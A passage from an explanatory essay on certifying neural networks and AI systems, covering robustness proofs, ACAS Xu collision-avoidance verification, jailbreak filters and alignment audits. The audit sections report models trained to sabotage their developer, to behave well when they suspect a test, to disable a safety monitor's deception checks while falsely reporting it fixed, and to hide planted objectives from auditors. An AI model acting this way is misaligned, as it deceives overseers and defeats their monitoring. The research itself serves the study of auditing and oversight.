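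Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it is to distinguish automated test conversations from real use. When they gave the program that writes the tests real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, its realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The differences between a test and real use therefore lie partly in these materials, most of which a certificate about one phrase does not cover.

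In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude to sabotage Anthropic. A tester posing as an employee then ordered it to release another model without permission. In its reasoning, the model mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and noted that if the order was a test, refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It looked up the override code given in the order, found no such code, and refused. Any certificate would have to cover the model's guess, based on the whole situation, about whether it was being tested.

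Complete invariance would also be a mistake. An agent that knows it is working on a disposable copy of a system can reasonably delete files it should leave alone on a live server. Someone has to decide, separately from the certificate, which differences in behaviour are acceptable.

### Certifying the overseer

A certificate might matter more for a language model's goals if it covers the reward model used in training rather than the language model itself. A reward model is a second network that scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement, and developers often train language models against one. The research nonprofit FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that weaknesses in such helper networks are more worrying than weaknesses in the main system. Training pushes the main system towards whatever scores well, including responses that exploit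 the reward model's errors. FAR.AI thinks that a main system with good aims need not be dangerous just because an attacker can fool it.

FAR.AI subjectively rates the risk of exploitation as high for training on a learned reward model, and as low to medium for copying human demonstrations and for tools that only inspect the finished system. It also doubts that greater skill makes a system more robust. Its researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

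A certificate for a reward model would bound how much its score can change when a response changes slightly. If the bound is 0.1 and a real improvement typically earns 1, a model trained on that score gains little from learning meaningless small edits. The certificate would be evidence about the trained model's goals because a cleaner training signal makes the intended goal more likely, not because it measures the finished model.

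The protection applies only inside the certified balls, but training searches all possible responses for high scores. It also doesn't prevent a reward model's consistent mistakes. A reward model that gives extra points to every reply ending with a film recommendation can be stable under small changes, and a certificate would then prove only that this preference is stable.

A saboteur can also disable a monitor, a program that watches a system for misconduct. Another of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It rewrote the functions that detect deception and attempts to avoid shutdown so that they returned nothing, then reported that the service was fixed. A certificate for the monitor's response to its inputs would not have helped, because the saboteur changed the monitor's code.

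### Planting a goal to see whether anyone finds it

Researchers can also look for goals directly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues, reports a test of this. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing about fifty supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring responses higher when they recommend films or add chocolate to recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it.

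The design is useful because the team left a few biases out of the later training. A model that had picked up dozens of separate habits would have no reason to exploit a bias it had only read about, but a model that aims for whatever reward models score highly would exploit it. The held-out biases help distinguish these two kinds of model, as a CoinRun frame with the coin behind the player helps distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that moves right.

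Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on the openly available Llama 3.3. A version trained only on examples of high-scoring responses didn't extend the behaviour to five biases left out of training, but a version trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses did. The training method can therefore determine whether a model acquires the wider aim.

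The team also examined the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks its internal activity into separate components. One component was active when the model exploited different biases, including needless decimal places and reminders to vote, and also when it read the training documents about them. This is a step towards finding an aim represented in the network. But the component also responds to chemistry and general technology, and the team doesn't report altering it to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They say they don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditor.

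### When robustness protects the wrong aim

An agent certified to go right does so more dependably, because no small disturbance to the screen will divert it. The same replication gives the clearest reason to be wary of robustness in a system whose aim is unknown. Before its last stage of training, the replicated model often revealed its objective to an automated questioner. The team then trained it on the questions that had worked, favoring answers that revealed nothing. After that, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the opening words of its answer. It still exploited the biases as often as before.

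This is robustness to questions rather than to pixel noise, and nobody proved it, so it is only an analogy for a certificate. It still matters for the direction of the effect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours among them, such as a hidden loyalty to one country. They used two methods to train the models to resist confessing, and the one that also penalized the original confessions worked better. An automated investigator with various tools found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and in 22.2% on the hardest.

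The three best tools in that benchmark write the start of the model's reply, have it write the user's side of the conversation, or make it continue plain text with no conversation. All three depend on the model behaving differently when its input takes an unfamiliar form. A model that behaved the same way across all these forms would be more robust and harder to audit. On the hardest group, the tools' advantage mostly disappeared.

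### What a clean audit is worth

Audits have measured detection rates, which can go into the same formula as the certificates. In AuditBench, an investigator with ordinary chat access named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and with the best tool in 58.0%. Suppose an auditor starts at even odds that a model has such a behaviour, and one run finds nothing. If runs on clean models never produced false alarms, the auditor's probability that the model is clean would rise to 1/(1 + 0.645), or 61%, with chat alone, to 70% with the best tool, and to 56% at the 22.2% rate for the hardest models.

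These are upper limits for this investigator, because it submitted ten guesses per run and a grader who knew the answer checked whether any of them was right. A real auditor has no such grader and would have to recognise the right guess. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, and a stronger one would probably find more. Repetition helps too. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent solved the game that Marks and colleagues devised in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic developed the agent on the same game, so it may do worse elsewhere.

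The earlier successes often depended on tracing the odd behaviour back to the training documents, and a goal that nobody planted may have no such documents. In 2026 Anthropic repeated the game without access to them. An auditor using the tool that turns internal states into text found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor using other tools to inspect the network's internals. At those rates, a single failed audit is only very weak evidence that a network has no hidden motive.

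A positive finding is much stronger evidence. Treutlein and colleagues gave a human auditor five models, three of them saboteurs, and about 2,100 test conversations with each, produced by an automated agent. Within two hours he identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each benign model less than 50%. Moving from even odds to 97% takes a likelihood ratio above 32. The agent's own summaries and average scores flagged only one saboteur, because the clearest evidence was in a few damning conversations among thousands of mildly odd ones. This was an easy case, since none of the three saboteurs had learned to hide from audits.

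All these rates come from goals that researchers planted in the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results vary with how the behaviour was planted, and that nobody knows how well they transfer to behaviours that arise naturally. Sometimes the planted behaviour is barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them, requiring each to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six may have been right.

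## Joining certificates across the input space

A single audit or certificate leaves most inputs unexamined. Unlike audits, certificates can be combined with no loss of certainty. If one proof covers one set of inputs and another covers a different set, together they cover both. With local robustness certificates, however, even an operator with plenty of computing time would reach a limit quite early when trying to certify ball after ball until they covered every important input.

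### One answer per chain

Suppose a verifier has certified balls around two inputs, x and z, and both balls contain some input w. The certificate at x gives f(w) = f(x), and the certificate at z gives f(w) = f(z), so f(x) = f(z). The same argument applies to a third ball that overlaps the second, and to each ball after that. So f is constant across any chain of overlapping certified balls, no matter how long the chain is or where it ends.

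A network gives each input only one answer, so certified balls with different answers never share an input. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) state this as a lemma in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*: if a network gives different answers at two inputs and is robust at radius ε around each, the inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the midpoint between them would lie within ε of both and would need two answers.

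The toy network answers A at (1, 0.5). At (1, −0.5), h1 is 0.5, h2 is 1.5 and y is −1, so it answers B. Under the maximum distance, the ball of radius 0.5 around the A input runs from x2 = 0 to x2 = 1, and the ball of the same radius around the B input runs from x2 = −1 to x2 = 0. They meet only on the line x2 = 0, where y is 0, which the network counts as B. A verifier can therefore certify the whole ball around (1, −0.5), including its edge, but only radii below 0.5 around (1, 0.5). The two inputs are 1 apart, the largest distance at which the lemma rules out certificates of radius 0.5 for both.

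Chains can extend far on either side of that line. Balls of radius 0.4 around (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5), (2, 0.5) and so on overlap, and together they prove that the answer is A throughout a strip of any length. But no chain crosses the line, and balls centered close to it must be tiny. At (1, 0.01), the radius must stay below 0.01.

The CoinRun agent is a coin-seeker because it acts differently when the coin is behind it than when the coin is ahead. That difference also means no chain of certificates can link a frame with the coin ahead to a frame with the coin behind.

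### Why the balls cannot cover everything

Leino and colleagues remark that a network can't be locally robust at every point unless it is degenerate. This holds for any connected domain, meaning one in which an unbroken path joins any two inputs. The cube of all possible images is connected because a straight line within it joins any two images.

If certified balls cover the whole domain even without their surfaces (as open balls), the classifier gives the same answer everywhere. On a path from an input with answer A to any other input, let p be the furthest point such that the answer is A all the way up to it. Some ball contains p. Because the ball is open, it also contains a stretch of the path just before p and, unless the path ends there, a stretch just after. The answer is the same throughout the ball, so if the path continued, the answer would still be A just after p, which contradicts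 the choice of p. The path therefore ends at p, and the other input also has answer A.

Real certificates include the surface of the ball, so the result requires finitely many balls. Suppose the path starts at an input with answer A and ends at one with another answer. Let p be the last point on the path that lies in a ball with answer A. Every later point lies in a ball with a different answer. Since there are finitely many balls, at least one ball with a different answer contains points as close to p as we like. That ball includes its surface, so it also contains p. Then p would have two answers, which is impossible.

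The argument fails with infinitely many balls, because closed balls can cover the toy network's whole B region, including the line x2 = 0, while ever smaller balls fill the A region right up to that line. But no verifier could finish certifying infinitely many balls.

Digitised inputs are a more practical exception to the result. When pixel values are stored as whole numbers, there is no value between 2 and 3. Balls of radius one around 1, 4 and 7 cover 0 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 8 without gaps or overlaps, and the classifier can give a different answer on each. Finitely many certificates could therefore cover every possible CIFAR-10 image without forcing the classifier to be constant. With balls of that size, this would take more than 10^5,900 certificates, which is as infeasible as the earlier volume calculation suggested.

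### Letting the network abstain

A network could avoid switching directly from one answer to another by abstaining near the boundaries between classes. Leino and colleagues call a classifier ε-globally-robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same answer or abstains on at least one. A band of abstentions at least ε wide then separates the classes. Cullen and colleagues describe this as replacing an infinitely thin boundary with a margin.

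The construction adds one more class, "abstain", to the network's outputs. Its score is the closest rival's score plus a Lipschitz bound on how much the top class's lead could shrink within a distance r. The network then gives an ordinary answer only where it is provably robust at radius r. Setting r to ε/2 makes the classifier ε-globally-robust. If two inputs within ε of each other both get ordinary answers, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so both answers must match the top ordinary class at the midpoint.

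In the toy network, we can take y as the score for A, 0 as the score for B, and 2 as the Lipschitz bound under the Euclidean distance. For ε = 0.5, r is 0.25, and the network answers only if y is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Where y = 2·x2, it abstains for x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, a strip 0.5 wide. It also abstains wherever both hidden neurons are off, which is the wedge to the left where x1 is below −|x2|. The original network answers B there only because y is exactly 0, so the margin is zero and the method can't certify any of the wedge.

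On real networks the bound is the main difficulty. Leino and colleagues report a global Lipschitz bound of about 12 million for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, which would make it abstain on practically every input. They reduced the bound to 15.8 by training the abstaining network directly, so that training penalized unnecessary steepness. Their network answered 77.0% of unaltered test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 58.4% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Because the bound is the same for every input, certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) objects that their way of computing Lipschitz bounds is not guaranteed to be sound. It therefore computes the bounds after training, using a program that has been proved correct.

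Global robustness is the first property in this account that constrains a network's behavior on inputs nobody has listed. A trigger that changes an input by less than ε can't switch a globally robust network from one answer to another on any input, although it can make the network abstain. The property doesn't fix which answer belongs in which region, so the coin-seeker and the right-goer could both have it, and a network that always abstains has it trivially. Leino and colleagues hope that a well-trained network will abstain only on inputs unlike the real data, but the definition doesn't ensure this. The toy network's margin grows as inputs move outward in the direction of (10, 5), so it abstains less readily on unfamiliar inputs there than on familiar ones near the boundary.

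### A case where the regions have names

In their 2017 blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, whereas security requires an upper bound. Proofs can provide one, but they saw two limits to proofs that a network's answer is constant around chosen points. Nobody can list all the points around which the answer should be constant, because nobody can imagine every input that will occur naturally. The neighbourhoods are also somewhat arbitrary. People use small balls because everyone agrees that the right label is constant inside them, but the true region for a label is presumably larger and has an irregular shape that is hard to specify. They argued that verification needs a definition of the legal inputs, meaning all those the network ought to handle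 correctly.

Engineers could write such a definition for one family of networks, those built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's advice originally came from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

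Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten rules for these networks and tried to prove each one over a whole region of encounters. Five of the ten show the range of results:

| Encounter | Rule | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching | never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proof for all 42 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | proof for 41, no result in time for 4 |
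| Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" never the worst option | 36 | proof for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Large vertical separation, any position | never a strong turn | 1 | no result in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left", intruder roughly behind | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample |

The team judged the 35 counterexamples acceptable behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The single counterexample in the last row was a real fault, a disagreement with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

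Unlike local robustness certificates, these proofs allow the answer to change inside the region. Under a rule such as "never clear of conflict", it can change from "weak left" to "strong right", as it should when the intruder's position changes. The overlap and covering results therefore don't apply. These proofs can cover a connected region completely without implying that the network is constant there, and joining proofs for neighbouring regions adds no restriction on the answers.

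The problem is tractable partly because the five inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, so an engineer can describe "directly ahead and approaching" by writing down a minimum and maximum for each. Cutting each range into ten parts gives only 100,000 boxes, whereas cutting each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers into ten gives 10^3,072. Each network also has just 300 ReLUs. That still allows 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of on and off, but Katz and colleagues often found that once the solver had split on about 10% of the neurons, considering the on and off cases separately, the tightened bounds determined the state of all the others. Proving the rule about distant, slow intruders on 41 networks took 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days.

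A larger region does not necessarily take longer to verify. Proving that one network's advice stays constant within 0.1 of a single encounter took about four hours, longer than proving one of the region rules (for an intruder ahead and moving away more slowly) on all 42 networks to which it applied. The team also tried to prove a global form of robustness by comparing two copies of a network, which doubles the number of neurons and removes the limit on the region. This worked only on small networks.

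Solvers have become much faster since then, as the 2026 competition results in the opening section showed. The 2017 proofs are slightly less than certain because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic. It checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues say these checks raise confidence without guaranteeing soundness.

Apart from that, the theorem for head-on encounters covers every speed, angle and distance in the stated ranges, including combinations that nobody has simulated. Certification of the system had previously relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a fault between the simulated cases. The theorem is evidence of good conduct in a way that robustness certificates are not, because the rule comes from people who know what a pilot should be told. It doesn't explain why the network gives its advice, but nobody needs to know that to rely on the rule. It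 also doesn't show that following the advice keeps aircraft apart, which depends on how they fly over time.

The method depends on having inputs whose ranges mean something. No range of input values picks out the photographs that show a child near a road, or the prompts that ask for help with a crime. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the solver to convolutional image networks, still cites the ACAS Xu result as the sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. Size is also an obstacle. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks in competition benchmarks, which mostly have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, with language models that can have hundreds of billions.

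### Sampling instead of covering

A tester who can't cover the input space with certificates can sample inputs and put a statistical bound on the failure rate. The tester draws n prompts independently from a fixed source, such as last month's user requests, and a judge marks each reply as a pass or a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, that is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. So if all 3,000 pass, the tester can say that the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, meaning that either the rate is that low or something with less than a 5% chance has happened. If one reply fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

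A failure rate of 0.1% means about a million failures in a billion uses. As a rule of thumb, n passes in a row bound the failure rate at 3/n, so a bound of one in a billion would take three billion passes.

This kind of certificate needs no access to the weights, works on a system of any size, and can test anything that a judge can score, including whether a reply served the user or some other aim. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many prompts are possible. For example, a recipe for prompts with 20 slots and 50 phrases for each slot makes about 10^34 prompts, and 3,000 draws from it would give the same 0.1% bound. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that the guarantees of statistical learning theory are often too conservative for engineers to use. Those guarantees have to account for the network having been fitted to its data. A fresh sample drawn after training avoids that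 problem, but the bound fails if the developer keeps retraining until the same 3,000 prompts pass.

The judge matters as well. If the judge notices only half of all failures, 3,000 passes bound the true rate at 0.2%.

The larger weakness is that the bound applies to the source of the prompts as a whole, not to any particular kind of prompt. Suppose one CoinRun level in 10,000 has the coin away from the wall, and an agent that always goes right fails on all of those levels and passes the rest. A random sample of 3,000 levels contains none of them 74% of the time, so the agent would usually get a perfect score. In a setting where one level in ten had a moved coin, the same agent would fail 10% of the time. Sampling only levels with a moved coin would expose the failure, but the tester would have to think of moving the coin first. The bound also doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds,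 because attackers don't choose prompts at random.

Tests of language models often have even less structure. Dolcetti and colleagues describe the usual practice as running experiments on large numbers of queries, without methods that can prove anything.

### Edited prompts

Some certificates for language models resemble those for images, but cover edits to text instead of changes to pixels. A one-word edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of an instruction, so a proof that the reply never changes when one word does would usually prove that the model has a fault. The more useful certificates cover a one-sided property, that a harmful request is still detected as harmful whatever an attacker adds to it.

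A method called erase-and-check certifies a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of those 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through. The proof is two lines long and assumes nothing about how the filter works internally.

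The number of checks depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens, the filter must check 166,751 versions. More checks mean more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would block 19% of harmless prompts if it ran 21 checks on each and its errors were independent, though errors on such similar texts probably aren't.

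Random deletion is a form of randomized smoothing. It deletes each token with probability 0.9, runs the classifier on what is left, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has replaced three tokens, all three are deleted with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and the remaining text is then the same as it would be for the original prompt. The attack can therefore shift the vote by at most about 27 percentage points, so an answer with more than about 77% of the vote is safe from it. The drawback is that the classifier has to work with about a tenth of the text.

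Erase-and-check has the advantage of certifying a property about harm, not just that the output stays constant. However, the guarantee depends on how well the filter recognises the plain request, which people can only measure by sampling. If an attacker rewords a request or spreads it over several messages, the result is a different plain request, and the proof doesn't connect it to the original.

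### What the hardness results rule out

Some writers argue that no amount of joining certificates could ever suffice, because verification is provably hard. The basic result is the NP-completeness of checking ReLU networks, and Katz and colleagues show the hardness by turning a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Write true as 1, false as 0, and "not c" as 1 − c. For a clause whose three terms have the values q1, q2 and q3, the expression

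1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up this expression over all n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when every clause holds. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

Network inputs can also be fractions, so the proof has to force each one close to 0 or 1. The expression printed in the paper doesn't do this, because it also allows 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero fixes the problem.

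This worst-case result implies that any given fast method will fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on a particular one. The ACAS Xu networks belong to the same NP-complete class, but solvers now handle them in minutes. Developers can also build and train networks that are easy to verify, as Leino and colleagues did.

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) proves that no procedure for certifying systems as aligned can be sound, general and tractable at once, although any two of these are possible together. A general procedure covers every possible input and certifies every aligned system. A tractable one runs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

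The statistical part of the argument is that a fast procedure can query the system on only finitely many inputs. Two systems can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere, so the procedure must give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. This holds for a procedure that only queries the system, and the same reasoning undermines a perfect score on 3,000 CoinRun levels. But verifiers in practice use the weights. For example, suppose the network is y = 1 + ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) and the rule is that y must always be positive. Interval bounds prove the rule for all infinitely many inputs in a single pass, because neither ReLU can be negative. Suppose we then subtract 100·ReLU(x1 − 10), the same hidden neuron that local certificates missed earlier. A tester who only tried inputs with x1 at most 10 would miss it too, but interval bounds over the whole domain immediately fail to certify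 the new network.

Agarwal's complexity argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to, because she requires a general procedure to certify every aligned system. A procedure that sometimes returns "unknown", as nearly all practical verifiers do, doesn't count as general. Interval bounds, for example, are sound and fast and can cover an unbounded domain, but they fail to certify many networks that obey the rule. Agarwal accepts that certification becomes possible again if we tolerate such failures.

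She adds that verification is undecidable for models powerful enough to simulate any computer program. This follows from Rice's theorem, under which no single program can decide a non-trivial property of what all other programs compute. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a deployed language model with a fixed context length and fixed precision, because such a model has finitely many possible prompts. There are still too many to check one by one, since a model that reads 200,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^1,000,000 possible prompts. More importantly, Rice's theorem only rules out one method that works for all programs, and people routinely prove things about individual programs. For example, if a wrapper deletes a certain password from every output before anyone sees it, the password never appears, whatever the model inside computes.

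The remaining part of the theorem concerns goals directly, and it is the weakest. Agarwal argues that two networks can compute the same function and still differ in alignment because their internal representations differ, for example in the order of their neurons. Yet the theorem's conditions also require alignment to depend only on the function the network computes, which contradicts this claim. Her evidence includes the CoinRun agents, but those act differently from coin-seekers once the coin moves, so the two don't compute the same function. If two networks did give identical outputs on every input, no difference between their aims could show up in use unless they were trained further.

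Her opening argument still holds despite these objections. Nobody has written down a function that measures how well a system is aligned, so a verifier has nothing to check against, however fast it runs and whatever it reads. The ACAS Xu team avoided this problem by checking only ten written rules about when to turn.

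## Joining certificates over time and across the parts of a system

Each of the ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks concerns a single run of one network. In flight the system runs once a second, and every turn it advises changes where the other aircraft will be, relative to it, at the next run. A classifier's label has no such effect on the next photograph. For a network that acts, a proof has to follow the closed loop, meaning the network and its surroundings taken together:

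aₜ = π(o(sₜ)),  sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, o is what the sensors report in that state, π is the network's policy, and P is how the world responds to the action aₜ. A certificate for the network covers only π, so a guarantee about where the system ends up must also account for o and P.

### The same run, with noise

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies the actions of agents for two Atari games, a pole-balancing task and simulated highway driving. Each agent estimates the future reward of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The method averages these estimates over Gaussian noise in the input, then computes a radius from the gap between the two highest averages, much as in randomized smoothing. If the estimates can range from 0 to 10, the two highest averages are 9 and 8, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, the radius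 is 0.05 × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.8)), or about 0.022.

Suppose the certified radius exceeds ε at every step of an undisturbed run, the environment is deterministic, and an attacker disturbs each observation by at most ε. The disturbed run starts in the same state, so the agent takes the same first action and reaches the same second state. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both runs have the same states and actions and earn the same reward.

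This is the best case for joining certificates over time, because nothing is lost in joining them. But if every step of a level is certified, a right-goer provably runs past the coin to the wall under noise, and a coin-seeker provably turns back for the coin. The certificates prove that each agent behaves as it would without noise, whichever goal that behavior served.

If one step lacks a certificate, the argument fails, because the agent may act differently there and reach states that nobody has checked. Wu and colleagues handle this with a search that works out which actions the noise could trigger in each state, simulates every branch, and takes the lowest total reward as the bound. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps would require about a million runs, although pruning and reusing repeated states reduce the work. The method also needs a deterministic environment that it can replay.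 In Pong, it gave bounds above zero only for a small range of disturbances.

### Certifying the total reward

An agent can survive a few changed actions. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way hardly matters while the ball is flying away from it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the result of the whole run and let individual actions change. Their agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation. If it wins with probability at least p, and an attacker changes its observations by a total Euclidean distance of at most B over the whole run, it still wins with probability at least

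Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

An agent that wins 99% of the time still wins at least 91% of the time when B equals σ, 63% at 2σ, and 25% at 3σ. The proof is difficult because an attacker can react to what the agent has done so far. Kumar and colleagues show that the guarantee against such an attacker is no worse than against one who uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

They estimated the bounds from 10,000 games per setting. In pole-balancing and one-round Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the average reward they could guarantee against any attack within the budget was higher than what undefended agents earned under one practical attack. For full games, the certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

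The version in CROP allows a disturbance of ε at every step, and its guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. Over H steps, the disturbances can add up to a Euclidean distance of ε√H. The guaranteed median reward is then the reward at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) of the agent's noisy but unattacked runs. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this is the 16th percentile for a run of 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is the 0.08th percentile, which is roughly the worst run in 1,300.

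Later work has improved the bounds without removing the problem. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that certified reward drops rapidly to zero as the radius grows, and attributes this to errors that accumulate at each step. Its training method achieved up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average reward directly by solving an optimisation problem, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this to users who dislike risk. Under its measure, an even gamble between 0 and 20 can be worth about 5.7 instead of the average, 10. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, but too much made the agents overcautious and lowered them.

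These guarantees also apply only to the agent with noise added. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), adding the noise cut the success rate without attacks to about 65%, so the paper deploys the agent without noise and reports the certificate only as a check on how smooth the policy is.

A bound on total reward is closer to a claim about aims than a bound on actions, because it concerns what the agent achieves. But it depends on the reward function given to the verifier. On CoinRun training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an equally skilled agent that heads right would get the same bound. On levels with the coin moved, the second agent's bound would fall sharply if the reward function rewarded collecting the coin, but would be high if it rewarded reaching the end of the level. Kumar and colleagues note that an earlier certified defence guaranteed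 only that the network's own estimate of its reward was stable. That guarantee is weaker still, because such estimates need not track the real reward, as happened with the CoinRun critic.

### Small doubts over a long run

If a guarantee holds at each step with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, it holds throughout a run of 1,000 steps with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the steps are not independent, the probability can be anywhere from 0, when every run has exactly one failure, to 99.9%, when any run that fails at one step fails at all of them. If it is unknown how failures cluster, the failure rate must be at most one in 100,000 per step to ensure 99% confidence in the whole run.

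The sampling error in smoothing certificates can be kept small over many steps with little loss of certified radius. Lowering the chance of a wrong certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million per step reduces the largest radius that 100,000 samples can support from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and keeps the chance of any wrong certificate over 1,000 steps below 0.1%. Taking more samples does not make it more certain that the next input lies in a certified ball, or that the world responds as the proof assumed.

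### Flying the collision-avoidance networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that aircraft that follow the networks' advice avoid each other. Most earlier work on these networks had concerned single runs, such as the proof that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and every encounter starts beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet.

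Bak and Tran worked backwards from the possible collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft had been closing vertically. For each group they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, ran the networks on those positions, and kept the positions where the networks would have produced the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until either no positions remained, which proves that no flight ends in that group, or the positions reached back beyond 60,760 feet, which gives a complete path into a collision. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run. A proof of safety therefore holds only for a system that does the same rounding.

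The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the flights on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft using the system is slow, and even turning as soon as the intruder comes into range is too late. In another, it is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder wraps around from −180° to 180°.

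This is consistent with the 2017 proofs, which limit only what a network may advise at one moment. Random simulation would rarely have found the problem either. When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When they were closing vertically, 150 million encounters produced seven.

Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounding never collides over a narrower range of speeds, when their aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks. The analysis assumed easier conditions than real flight, where intruders turn and pilots react late, which makes the collisions more worrying and the safety proof less useful. The networks are an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence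 about later versions of the system.

### Proofs that last as long as the run

Working backwards is one way of computing reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at a given time. They can also be computed forwards, as in the example of a car that keeps to its lane. Let x be the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, with the lane's edges at 1 and −1. Each second the controller moves the car towards the centre by half its measured offset, so with perfect measurement the next x is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. A car that starts anywhere in the lane is within 0.5 metres of the centre after one second and within 0.25 after two.

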